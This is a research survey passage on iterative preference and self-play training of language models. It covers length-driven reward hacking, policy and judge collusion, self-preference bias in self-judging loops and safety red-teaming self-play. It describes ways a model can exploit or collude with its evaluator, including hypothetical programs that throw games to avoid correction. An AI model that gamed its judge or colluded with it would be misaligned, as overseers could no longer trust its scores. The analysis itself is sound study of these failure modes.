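Length growth was an early sign of this problem in preference loops. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OpenChat 3.5, for three rounds. The evaluator was Starling-RM-34B, a frozen reward model. The first round used existing answers from a preference dataset, and later rounds used the policy's own.

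By the third round of ordinary iterative DPO, answers averaged about 5,600 characters (AlpacaEval's unit of length), compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4 and 1,376 for the starting model. Liu and colleagues say the long answers contain meaningless repetition and overly complex reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
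| DPO on the first round's data | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds of DPO | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

The paper's text gives the length-adjusted win rate after three rounds as 12%, but its table gives 45.5%. The raw and adjusted rates differ by 12.1 percentage points, so the text probably reports that difference by mistake. Length explains part of the improvement on AlpacaEval, but far from all of it.

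The fall on Arena-Hard from 22.1% to 18.1% is better evidence of overspecialisation, because the policy improved on another outside test at the same time. The MT-Bench score also fell, but the benchmark has only 80 questions, so the difference could easily be noise.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose adds the difference in length to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

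where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha = 0.02$. Suppose the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. The length term is then 2, which makes the loss small before training has changed anything, and the pair's initial weight in the gradient is 0.12 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.88. The policy thus learns most from pairs in which the better answer is also shorter.

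With this penalty in the second and third rounds, the final answers averaged 2,045 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate was higher than without it. But another neglected quality still suffered, as accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.0% to 65.8%.

The frozen reward model was still useful after three rounds. When Liu and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 answers from the final policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 50.5% to 61.6%. However, the reward model's training data contained rankings by GPT-4, which is also AlpacaEval's judge, so some of the gain may come from matching GPT-4's preferences rather than from better answers.

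Length bias is the easiest evaluator bias to correct, because a program can measure length. Length-adjusted win rates make padding easier to spot, and length penalties like the one in DICE discourage it. These methods correct for a known bias without making the evaluator better at recognising quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, so newer evaluators don't seem to have solved it.

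### Do adapting opponents help?

If fixed tests cause overspecialisation, opponents that adapt should reduce it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the two fairly directly in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both an attacker, trained to provoke harmful answers or needless refusals, and a defender, trained to avoid both. A separate, frozen model judges the results. They also trained a defender against a fixed set of attacks.

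The table gives results for Qwen2.5 14B. Attack success is the share of adversarial harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer, so lower is better. Some versions also included supervised fine-tuning on answers from the original model, to preserve its general abilities.

| Training | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, WildJailbreak | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
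| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, with fine-tuning | 12.2% | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with fine-tuning | 8.0% | 37.2% | 38.1% |

The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect against them, but it was less robust on these benchmarks than the self-play defender. Similarly, an attacker facing a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

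Self-play wasn't better on every measure. With fine-tuning, the two kinds of defender were almost tied on one of the other attack benchmarks, and the self-play version complied with slightly fewer harmless requests on another test. Self-play also generated about 50% more training samples, which could explain part of its advantage.

Training against adapting opponents also didn't protect general conversational ability, which the reward left out. Without extra fine-tuning on the original model's answers, the AlpacaEval win rate fell sharply under both kinds of training. A self-play version without private reasoning before each answer kept a win rate of 37.7%, so the decline seems to depend partly on the reasoning format. The fine-tuning prevented the decline by adding a training signal for general conversation.

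Because the judge stayed fixed, the policy could also have overfitted to it. Liu and colleagues found safety gains on tests that used other judges, and training with a different judge also worked, so overfitting to one judge probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

#### Self-play that overfitted

Self-play can also produce a policy that works well only with copies of itself. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, trained GPT-3.5 on a negotiation game. Two players discuss how to divide some books, hats and balls, then privately submit the items they each want. The deal is valid only if the two proposals add up to exactly the available items. If $X$ and $Y$ are the values of the items that the two players receive, the first player's reward is

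$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

The game is cooperative when $\lambda = 1$, partly competitive when $\lambda = 0$, and strictly competitive when $\lambda = -1$. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average.

In the partly competitive game, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against humans. In the cooperative version, the average score with humans also rose, from 4.6 to 11.6. In the strictly competitive game, the model got better at reaching valid deals with itself, but in preliminary tests it failed to reach agreement in about 95% of games with humans. It also failed to improve against GPT-4.

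The model had learned to submit the items the other player should receive. Suppose there are three books, two hats and one ball, and the players agree that the first will take the books. If both players make this mistake, the first submits two hats and a ball and the second submits three books. The proposals add up to the available items, so the deal is valid. If only the first player makes it, both submit two hats and a ball, and the deal fails.

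Liao and colleagues blame the scarcity of successful games. Because so few dialogues earned positive scores, they also kept those that scored zero but ended in a valid deal, so a strange strategy that happened to produce deals could come to dominate the training data. The structure of the game probably mattered too. A private convention helps a model when success depends on matching a copy of itself, whereas in Self-RedTeam a separate judge decides whether an answer is harmful.

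The partly competitive game also showed signs of overfitting. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on games played by GPT-4 and then added self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the model's self-play score barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6, but its score with humans fell from 5.8 to 3.6. When the initial data came from human games, the score with humans fell only from 5.7 to 5.5. An opponent that adapts therefore does not necessarily play in varied ways.

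### Pareto coevolution

Averaging test results allows a candidate to make up for failing one test by passing another. Pareto coevolution prevents this by treating each test as a separate objective. If $G(a,e)$ is candidate $a$'s result on test $e$, then $a$ dominates $b$ when

$$G(a,e) \ge G(b,e) \text{ for every test } e, \quad \text{and} \quad G(a,e) > G(b,e) \text{ for at least one}$$

The algorithm discards dominated candidates and keeps the rest, which form the Pareto front. Here are the three tennis players again, with two accuracy tests added.

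| Player | Power, accuracy | Power 5.5 | Power 6.5 | Accuracy 3 | Accuracy 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| B | 6, 4 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | 7, 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

With only the power tests, C dominates both other players. After we add the easier accuracy test, C no longer dominates B, but B still dominates A. After we add the harder one, no player dominates A either, so all three are on the front. This is correct, because each player is better than each of the others at something.

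#### Keeping tests that discriminate

Pareto coevolution therefore works only if the tests reveal the relevant differences. De Jong and Pollack score tests by the distinctions they make. A test makes a distinction when one candidate does better on it than another. Three players have six possible distinctions, counting "A above B" and "B above A" separately, and the four tests cover all of them. For $n$ candidates, $n^2$ tests are always enough.

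This criterion differs from rewarding tests that about half the candidates pass. Only C passes the harder power test, but the algorithm has to keep that test because no other test places C above B.

De Jong and Pollack prove that if a set of tests makes every possible distinction among the candidates, dominance on the tests is the same as dominance on the underlying dimensions. The algorithm works without identifying those dimensions. The proof requires that every real improvement shows up on some possible test and that no test shows an improvement where there is none.

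They built an algorithm, DELPHI, on this principle. A new candidate can replace an old one only by dominating it. A new test can replace only its parent, and only if it makes all the parent's distinctions and at least one more. In the five-dimensional game, averaged over 100 runs, only methods that used this rule for tests kept improving on every dimension. In another experiment, they rotated the underlying dimensions by 30 degrees, and the tests still roughly lined up with them.

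Discarding a test that seems inferior can erase progress. In *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive*, De Jong gives the example of a candidate that passes test 1 but fails test 2. Test 2 appears better because it defeats the candidate, so the algorithm discards test 1. A new candidate then arrives that passes test 2 but fails test 1. Without test 1, it appears to dominate the old candidate and replaces it, and the ability to pass test 1 is lost.

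De Jong's archive avoids this by keeping every test that has revealed a useful candidate. He proves that once a stored candidate can pass a given set of stored tests, the archive will always contain a candidate that can pass that set. The archive also accepts candidates that don't dominate an existing one. This helped when he rounded all values down to the nearest 0.25, which hid small improvements. DELPHI stalled on this version of the game, while the archive kept improving.

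### Rubrics, ensembles and refreshed evaluators

One simpler way for language model developers to broaden an evaluator is to use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. A rubric can prevent a known omission, but someone has to think of the criteria first. Adding up the scores also brings back the trade-offs that Pareto coevolution avoids. Under the five-point grading prompt that Yuan and colleagues used, an answer could make up for a point lost on clarity with a point for expertise.

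An ensemble combines several reward models. Averaging their scores cancels some of their individual errors. Taking the lowest score is closer to the Pareto approach, because a high score from one model can't make up for a low score from another. Neither method helps much with errors that all the models share, and models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. The mixed results that Wolf and colleagues got from ensembles are consistent with this.

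Updating the evaluator with comparisons of the policy's latest answers adds tests for the kinds of answers the policy now produces, but it still can't reveal a quality that the labellers ignore.

Pareto coevolution can discover useful tests nobody specified, but it is vulnerable to reward hacking. A judge that rewards padding breaks the condition that no test may show a false improvement. If developers average ten tests and only one rewards padding, the other nine can outweigh it. Under Pareto selection, a padded answer that does best on that one test stays on the Pareto front however badly it does on the others. A judge that guesses at random causes similar trouble because it appears to make many distinctions between answers. Before keeping a test, developers would need to check that its distinctions persist when the judge repeats the comparison.

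### Testing the objections to Pareto coevolution

Cartlidge raises three practical objections to Pareto coevolution: the front takes a lot of computation to find, it may grow very large, and it is unclear which of its members to use.

Most of the computation comes from running every candidate on every test. DELPHI's experiments used 100 candidates and 100 tests, which gives 10,000 results per generation. That takes very little computation in the numbers game but a lot with a language-model judge. Scoring 16 answers on 10 criteria takes 160 judgements per prompt, compared with 16 if each answer gets a single overall score.

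The front grows too large mainly when there are many objectives. If 100 candidates have random, independent scores, about 5 are on the front with two objectives and about 14 with three. With ten, at least 90 are, so selection can discard almost none of them. In de Jong's experiment, the set of candidates stayed small over 10,000 generations, but his game had only three underlying dimensions. The set of tests kept growing because the algorithm never discarded any. He reports that a version with limited storage also made sustained progress, although without the guarantee against losing abilities. In preference loops of three or four rounds, growing storage matters little, but having too many objectives is still a concern.

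In a preference loop, developers could avoid choosing a member of the front by using dominance only to select training pairs. The chosen answer would have to be at least as good as the rejected one on every criterion, and DPO would still produce a single policy. With $m$ independent criteria and no ties, the chance that one of two random answers dominates the other is $2^{1-m}$. Four answers make six pairs, so two criteria would leave three usable pairs on average, while five would leave about 0.4. Real criteria often agree with one another, which would raise these numbers, but a strict rule with many criteria could still leave too little training data. A more practical rule would require dominance only on a few qualities that the developer is unwilling to trade away, such as accuracy and safety, and add up the scores for the rest.

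## Stagnation when the model judges itself

When a policy grades its own answers, the evaluator may or may not improve from round to round, and the scores inside the loop may look the same either way. Researchers found a similar problem in programs that learn games by playing against themselves, which sometimes settle into poor play that their training never penalises.

### Mediocre stable states

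*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) describes learning as a game between a teacher, who tries to expose the student's weaknesses, and a student, who tries to satisfy the teacher and avoid further correction. Neither aim is the same as performing well by outside standards, so the game can settle into a mediocre stable state, a Nash equilibrium in which the student is still poor by those standards but neither side gains by changing alone. The paper's everyday example is a student who gets every answer right and rewards the teacher with good evaluations for not asking anything harder. Ficici and Pollack also wrote about such states in 1998, and *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) summarises them as equilibria where both sides stop innovating.

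In some of these states, the two sides collude by helping each other avoid correction. Suppose two chess programs swap colours after every game, and each loses on purpose when it plays black. Each wins half its games, as two evenly matched grandmasters might, but neither has learned to play black, or to win as white against an opponent that tries to win.

If the programs' only goal is to win, an arrangement in which both throw their games as black isn't stable, because either would gain by trying to win as black. It can be stable if their goal is to avoid correction. Suppose training changes a program only when it loses both games of a pair. While both throw their games as black, each wins one game per pair, so neither is changed. If both played seriously, with an even chance in each game, each would lose both games a quarter of the time. A program that started trying to win as black would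 be safe from correction only until its opponent did the same.

A group can also get stuck without any exchange of favours. Suppose 100 programs predict coin tosses that secretly alternate between heads and tails. Half always call heads and half always call tails. Each program is right half the time, and half the group is right on every toss, so the group looks balanced, but a program that learned the pattern would always be right. If the correct programs split one point per toss, the even split also restores itself, because programs in the smaller group earn more. With 60 programs calling heads and 40 calling tails, each heads program would earn 1/60 of a point on half the tosses, and each tails program would earn 1/40 on the other half. Only a program that is right more than half the time could break the split, and small changes to a fixed call may never produce one.

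Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, observed a similar split among hosts in a simulation with two populations of 50 strings, hosts and parasites. A host won by matching a parasite in at least 30 places. Each contest counted either the ones or the zeros in the parasite's string, usually whichever were more common. When hosts had to share the credit for beating a parasite, they quickly divided into specialists in ones and specialists in zeros. Together they won about half their contests and never found the generalist strategy that existed, so each specialist remained extremely vulnerable in contests that counted the other digit.

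Reducing virulence, so that parasites are no longer rewarded for winning every contest, broke up this split. The parasites gave up some wins, and the hosts became generalists. The parasites also remained hard to predict, so the two sides hadn't begun to collude. Cartlidge and Bullock present typical runs rather than success rates, so the remedy's reliability is unclear.

#### Why backgammon was different

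Pollack and Blair introduced the idea of a mediocre stable state to explain why self-play had worked so well in backgammon. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon had become one of the world's best players mainly by playing itself. Pollack and Blair did surprisingly well with a much cruder method. They set all 3,980 weights of a neural network to zero and had it play slightly altered copies of itself. When a copy won clearly, they moved the network's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 generations, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

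*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* credits much of its network's success to the game. Backgammon has no draws, so two players can't settle for one, and the dice keep putting them in unfamiliar positions. While the two sides' pieces can still block each other, each side's chance of winning usually stays between about 15% and 85%, so a deliberately bad opening doesn't give the opponent an easy win. Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* that the network was substantially weaker than his own from 1992, probably because the cruder training method learned only a linear approximation of good play. Backgammon may prevent collusion, but how well the network plays still depends on the learning algorithm.

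Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, explain how collusion sustains itself through positive feedback. If players steer games towards one style of play, specialists in that style do better, which makes steering towards it more worthwhile. An adapting opponent can interrupt this feedback by learning to punish the style. But if the opponent also steers towards it, coevolution adds a new feedback loop without removing the old one.

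### From game players to self-judging

The worry about self-judging is that a style of answer could play the same role as a style of play. The argument has four premises:

1. The policy and the judge share weights.
2. They therefore make correlated errors, so the judge tends to accept the policy's mistakes.
3. The judge favours the policy's own style.
4. Training on the judge's choices reinforces that style.

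If all four premises hold, the loop could settle at a point where the judge scores the policy's outputs highly and neither detects what is missing. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop shares weights between judge and policy by design, but the other three premises need evidence.

#### Correlated errors

The evidence for correlated errors is mostly indirect. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work showing that judges favour models that behave like them, and other work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. A judge that rates text higher because it is familiar would probably accept many of the policy's mistakes.

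However, evaluators that share weights can still disagree. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model prompted to act as a judge with the same model's implicit reward from DPO. The two evaluators disagreed on about half of the training pairs in all three rounds, which is the rate expected by chance.

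On labelled pairs from a separate benchmark, RewardBench, the evaluators were more accurate when they agreed than either was alone. If they always made the same errors, agreement would add no information. If their errors were independent and they were right 60% and 70% of the time, they would agree on 54% of pairs and be right on 78% of those. Some of the improvement could come from easy pairs, on which both are likely to be right, but the same model weights can evidently produce different judgments.

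This comparison doesn't measure how often the judge shares the policy's mistakes. To measure that, researchers would need to compare how often the judge accepts the policy's wrong answers with how often it accepts equally wrong answers from another model.

#### Self-preference

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether a judge chooses its own wrong answer because it favours itself or because the question is too hard for it to judge. The method compares how often the judge chooses its own wrong answers with how often it chooses wrong answers from a stand-in model of similar ability. If these rates were 40% and 37%, only the difference of 3 percentage points would count as self-preference.

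*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical answers, instead holds the answer fixed. Every judge ranks the same list, with 1 as the best rank, and the bias for one answer is

$$D = \bar R_{\text{outside}} - R_{\text{own}}$$

where $\bar R_{\text{outside}}$ is the average rank from other models' judges and $R_{\text{own}}$ is the rank from the judge that wrote it. If the outside judges rank an answer 3.5 on average and its own judge ranks it 2, the bias is 1.5. A model gets no credit for self-preference merely because it writes good answers.

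*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality and defines the bias so that a judge can favour or disfavour its own work. *Who Judges Matters* also cites 2025 research that used tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from better work, and a study that still found a preference for related models after adjusting for quality. At least some judges therefore seem to have the bias, but the fact that a judge often chooses its own answers isn't enough to establish it.

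Even a judge's strong preference for its own answers may have no effect in an ordinary self-judging loop. All the answers to a prompt come from the same policy, so if the judge adds half a point to each, the ranking stays the same. In such a loop, the bias matters only if the judge favours the answers most typical of the policy, as the connection with perplexity suggests it might. The bias matters more in Temporal Self-Rewarding, which compares the current policy's answers with an older model's, because a bonus for familiar answers could make the current policy look better than it is.

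#### Reinforcing the judge's taste

A judge's small bias towards a familiar style could quickly increase that style's share of the policy's answers. Suppose half of the answers use the style, and the judge prefers it in 55% of comparisons where two answers are equally good but only one uses it. The ideal self-play update with $\eta = 10$ then multiplies the odds of the style by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65, in each round. Its share rises from 50% to 62%, 73% and 82% over three rounds, even though the bias never changes. If training also strengthened the judge's bias, the share would rise faster.

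Zhou and colleagues' self-rewarding baseline is an example of reinforcement in practice. They trained Mistral 7B Instruct for three rounds, with 4,000 prompts per round and four answers per prompt. The model scored each answer separately, much as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
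| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The unadjusted win rate kept rising, but the adjusted rate peaked after one round. The policy was mostly learning to write longer answers. On a weaker Mistral model without the standard instruction training, the adjusted rate also peaked in the first round, at 12.6%, then fell to 10.7%.

An inaccurate judge could explain this stall without collusion. When prompted to judge RewardBench pairs, the Instruct model was right in about 60% of the cases where it gave a usable verdict, and the weaker model in about 50%. When Zhou and colleagues trained the weaker model with an outside reward model instead, its adjusted win rate rose in every round and reached 15.9%. The policy therefore still had room to improve, and the judge was probably limiting it.

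### Collusion, drift and stalled judges

Collusion requires both sides to gain, but Yuan and colleagues' loop gives the judge no reward of its own. If such a loop stalls, the judge is more likely to have drifted or stopped improving than to have colluded, and these problems need different tests.

| Problem | What changes | Does the judge gain? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Both sides learn to avoid correction | Yes | Remove the judge's reward and see whether the behaviour disappears |
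| Judge drift | The judge's verdicts on the same answers | Not necessarily | Have every checkpoint grade one fixed set of labelled answers |
| Stalled judge | The answers become harder to tell apart, but the judge doesn't improve | No | Compare accuracy on the fixed answers with accuracy on the latest ones |

Drift can make the judge better or worse. In Yuan and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose, an improvement by that measure. In Zhou and colleagues' baseline on the Instruct model, accuracy gradually fell on pairs where the prompted judge and the implicit reward agreed. The two experiments used different models and test pairs, but self-judging plausibly works better when the judge starts out competent.

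Collusion is easier to imagine when training rewards both roles. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues on code repair, in which one role writes bugs and the other fixes them. Training made the model better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing bugs written by humans. This could reflect collusion, with both roles keeping to familiar kinds of bugs, but it doesn't establish it, because the bug writer may simply have been unable to produce more varied ones.

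### One adapter for two jobs

Sharing weights can cause problems even when the evaluator's verdicts are correct. Batjargal and Tomuro trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, with rewards from unit tests rather than from its own judgement. They froze the original weights and trained an adapter, a set of added weights making up about 1% of the total.

The control run used the test results only to train the model to write better programs. It sampled four to eight solutions per problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A second run did the same, then reused the solutions to train the same adapter to pick the better of two programs and to repair failing programs using their error messages. The researchers trained both runs on 311 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and tested them on 100 held-out MBPP problems and on HumanEval, a separate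 set of 164 problems.

The table compares the runs after five rounds. Before training, the model solved 79.6% of HumanEval and 63.4% of the held-out MBPP problems on a single attempt.

| Measure after five rounds | Programs only | Programs, comparison and repair |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| HumanEval | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Held-out MBPP | 63.6% | 62.8% |
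| Success on training problems | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Tokens per training solution | About 180 | 95 |

The run with the extra tasks drifted about 34 times as far from the original model, despite a stronger KL penalty. Its success on the training problems reached 69.6% in the sixth round, while its HumanEval score stayed below its starting level at 77.4%. The model also got no better at repairs, fixing 4 of 34 failing programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end.

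Batjargal and Tomuro think the tasks required incompatible changes to the adapter, because choosing between two programs takes a single token and writing one takes many. This would also explain the shorter solutions. They recommend trying separate adapters for generating and evaluating, but haven't tested this.

The drift is more convincing than the fall on HumanEval. The two runs' HumanEval scores differ by about four problems, from a single random seed, and Batjargal and Tomuro consider this too small to call significant. The second run also took more training steps, which may explain some of the drift. The repair task had 20 times the weight of the comparison task, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of adding repair training rather than a judge. The result suggests that two roles can interfere with each other even when neither is dishonest or biased.

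### Training the judge too

If the judge stops improving because it isn't trained, one remedy is to reward good judging. In meta-rewarding, introduced in 2024, the same model also acts as a meta-judge, evaluating its judgements of its own answers. Training then aims to improve both its judging and its answers.

Meta-rewarding addresses the missing incentive, but it adds no outside information. If the meta-judge scores long, confident explanations higher, the judge can learn to write them whether or not its own scores are right. Rewarding the judge also makes collusion possible if the meta-judge favours lenient grading, because the policy and the judge would then both gain from high scores. Developers could guard against this by checking the judge on labelled pairs that neither the policy nor the judge trains on.

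*The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge article, describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents and their evaluators improve each other. Its developers call the work preliminary and say they need longer searches to learn how far it can scale.

#### Consistency between rounds

CREAM, another method from 2024, uses regularisation to make the DPO rewards more consistent from one round to the next. A preference that persists through a round of training is less likely to be noise, so this should make the labels more reliable.

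Consistency between checkpoints offers less protection against bias, because a judge that always prefers longer answers is perfectly consistent. Slow drift could also go unnoticed, because each checkpoint is similar to the last. If every checkpoint agrees with its predecessor on 95% of pairs, the third checkpoint after the original could disagree with the original on as many as 15%.

#### Consistency within a round

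Zhou and colleagues instead try to make the two evaluators inside one model agree. Their method, self-consistent internal rewards, takes two answers and asks each evaluator for the probability that the first is better. When one evaluator is more than 70% confident, a consistency loss pulls the other towards its verdict and makes the other more confident too. The model trains on the pair with DPO only if both evaluators prefer the same answer:

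$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{1}[\text{both prefer the same answer}]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha = 1$. The evaluators label the pairs during training, so the labels can change within a round.

Over three rounds, the weaker Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, well above the 15.9% obtained with the outside reward model. The Instruct model's rate rose from 22.1% to 28.8%, 34.8% and 35.0% in successive rounds. The method therefore avoided the early decline, although the Instruct model had almost stopped improving by the third round.

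Consistency probably explains only part of this advantage. The method also compares answers directly instead of scoring them separately, averages four versions of the judge's prompt, and penalises length. When Zhou and colleagues reran the weaker model's third round, the adjusted win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7% without the consistency loss, and to 22.4% without the agreement filter. Removing either component reduced the full method's 6.4-point gain by roughly 2 points.

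Of these remedies, the consistency loss is the most likely to encourage collusion, because it rewards two evaluators for agreeing whether or not they are right. For example, both could learn to choose the longer answer. The entropy term, which makes them confident, prevents them from calling every pair a tie, but it doesn't prevent them from agreeing on a bad rule. In this experiment, accuracy on agreed pairs improved over the rounds for the Instruct model, so the evaluators weren't agreeing at the expense of accuracy. A longer run would need the same accuracy check in every round.

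### Can theory guarantee improvement?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers the strongest theoretical case for self-judging. Its reward is the policy's own log-probability, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the answer the policy considers most probable after round $t$. The policy's condition number is

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

which is 1 if the policy always gives its favourite answer and grows as its answers become more spread out. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

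- The set of possible models includes the exact optimum of the training objective.
- The KL penalty's weight is at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per round.
- The favourite answer has a probability of at least $c > 0$ on every prompt and in every round.
- Its log-probability always exceeds the runner-up's by at least $\gamma > 0$.

Then, with high probability and leaving out logarithmic factors, the policy after $T$ rounds satisfies

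$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the policy is still unsure of its favourite answer. With more comparisons per round, this share has a lower upper limit. The term $B_T$, which depends on the starting model, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

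#### Confidence or quality?

The theorem guarantees confidence, not quality. With this reward, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Three answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% move to 46%, 36% and 18% after one round, and to 73%, 25% and 2% after three. Their order never changes, so the most probable answer gains probability in the same way whether it is right or wrong.

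This can still be useful. Suppose the favourite is correct on 60% of prompts, and the 35% answer is correct on the rest. Sampling from the starting policy gives a correct answer 38% of the time. As the policy concentrates on its favourites, accuracy approaches 60% and the loop settles into a mediocre stable state without collusion. The policy gives its favourite answer more reliably, but has no way to detect when that answer is wrong.

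The bound also supports repeated rounds less strongly than it appears. Since $c$ is the lowest confidence across all prompts and rounds, including the start, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The sum $A + B_T$ is therefore at most $2/\sqrt c$ after one round and never falls below $1/\sqrt c$, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. Assuming that confidence never falls below $c$ also assumes some of the stability that the theorem is supposed to explain.

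For long answers, the bound may be too loose to rule anything out. If no token in a 100-token answer has a probability above 90%, the whole answer has a probability of at most about 1 in 38,000. With $c$ at that value and 5,000 comparisons, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is about 2.8 before dividing by $\gamma\delta$. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound would be useful only if $\gamma$ were large, and near-identical wordings of the favourite answer would normally make it small.

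#### Log-probability and prompted judges

The log-probability reward resembles the rewards used in some real training loops. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* cites a 2025 study in which such rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, where a confident answer may well be correct. The log-probability reward is less like a judge that reads an answer and grades it against criteria.

Using an answer's total log-probability as the reward favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. If every token had a probability of 90%, a 200-token answer would score about $-21$ and a 400-token answer about $-42$. In contrast, answers grew longer in every round of the prompted-judge loops of Yuan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues. The theorem assumes that all answers have the same length, so it doesn't cover this difference.

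The reported links between self-preference and perplexity suggest that the judge partly rewards text for being probable. To measure this, researchers could calculate the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the policy's log-probabilities for the same answers in each round, after adjusting for length. If the correlation rose while accuracy on labelled answers stayed flat, the judge would be learning to reward the policy's confidence instead of the quality of its answers.

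## Loss of diversity

Rewarding a policy for its own confidence makes its answers less varied by design. Other preference loops can lose variety unintentionally, which leaves later rounds with less to select from. Wolf and colleagues suspected this loss of variety in the policies that overoptimised early and never recovered, even after the evaluator improved.

### Four kinds of diversity

Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least four things, and a loop can lose one while keeping the others.

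| Variety among | What losing it looks like | Typical measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to one prompt | Every solution uses the same method | Policy entropy | Rewording one solution counts as variety |
| Problems | The proposer keeps writing the same question | Word overlap, distance between embeddings | New names and numbers look like new questions |
| Skills exercised | Every problem needs the same technique | Similarity of the programs that solve the problems | It depends on the model that writes the programs |
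| Stored checkpoints | All the old opponents have the same weaknesses | Which tests each checkpoint passes | Weights can differ when behaviour doesn't |

Policy entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it as an average over the tokens of each answer, then over answers and prompts:

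$$\mathcal{H}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathcal{H}_t\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H}_t = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})\log \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

(RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as an automatic check of the final answer.) This average can hide an important loss of diversity. Suppose one early token in a 500-token solution decides between algebra and geometry, and the policy picks each half the time. That token contributes $0.693/500$, or about 0.0014, to the solution's average. If the policy stopped using geometry, the average would barely change.

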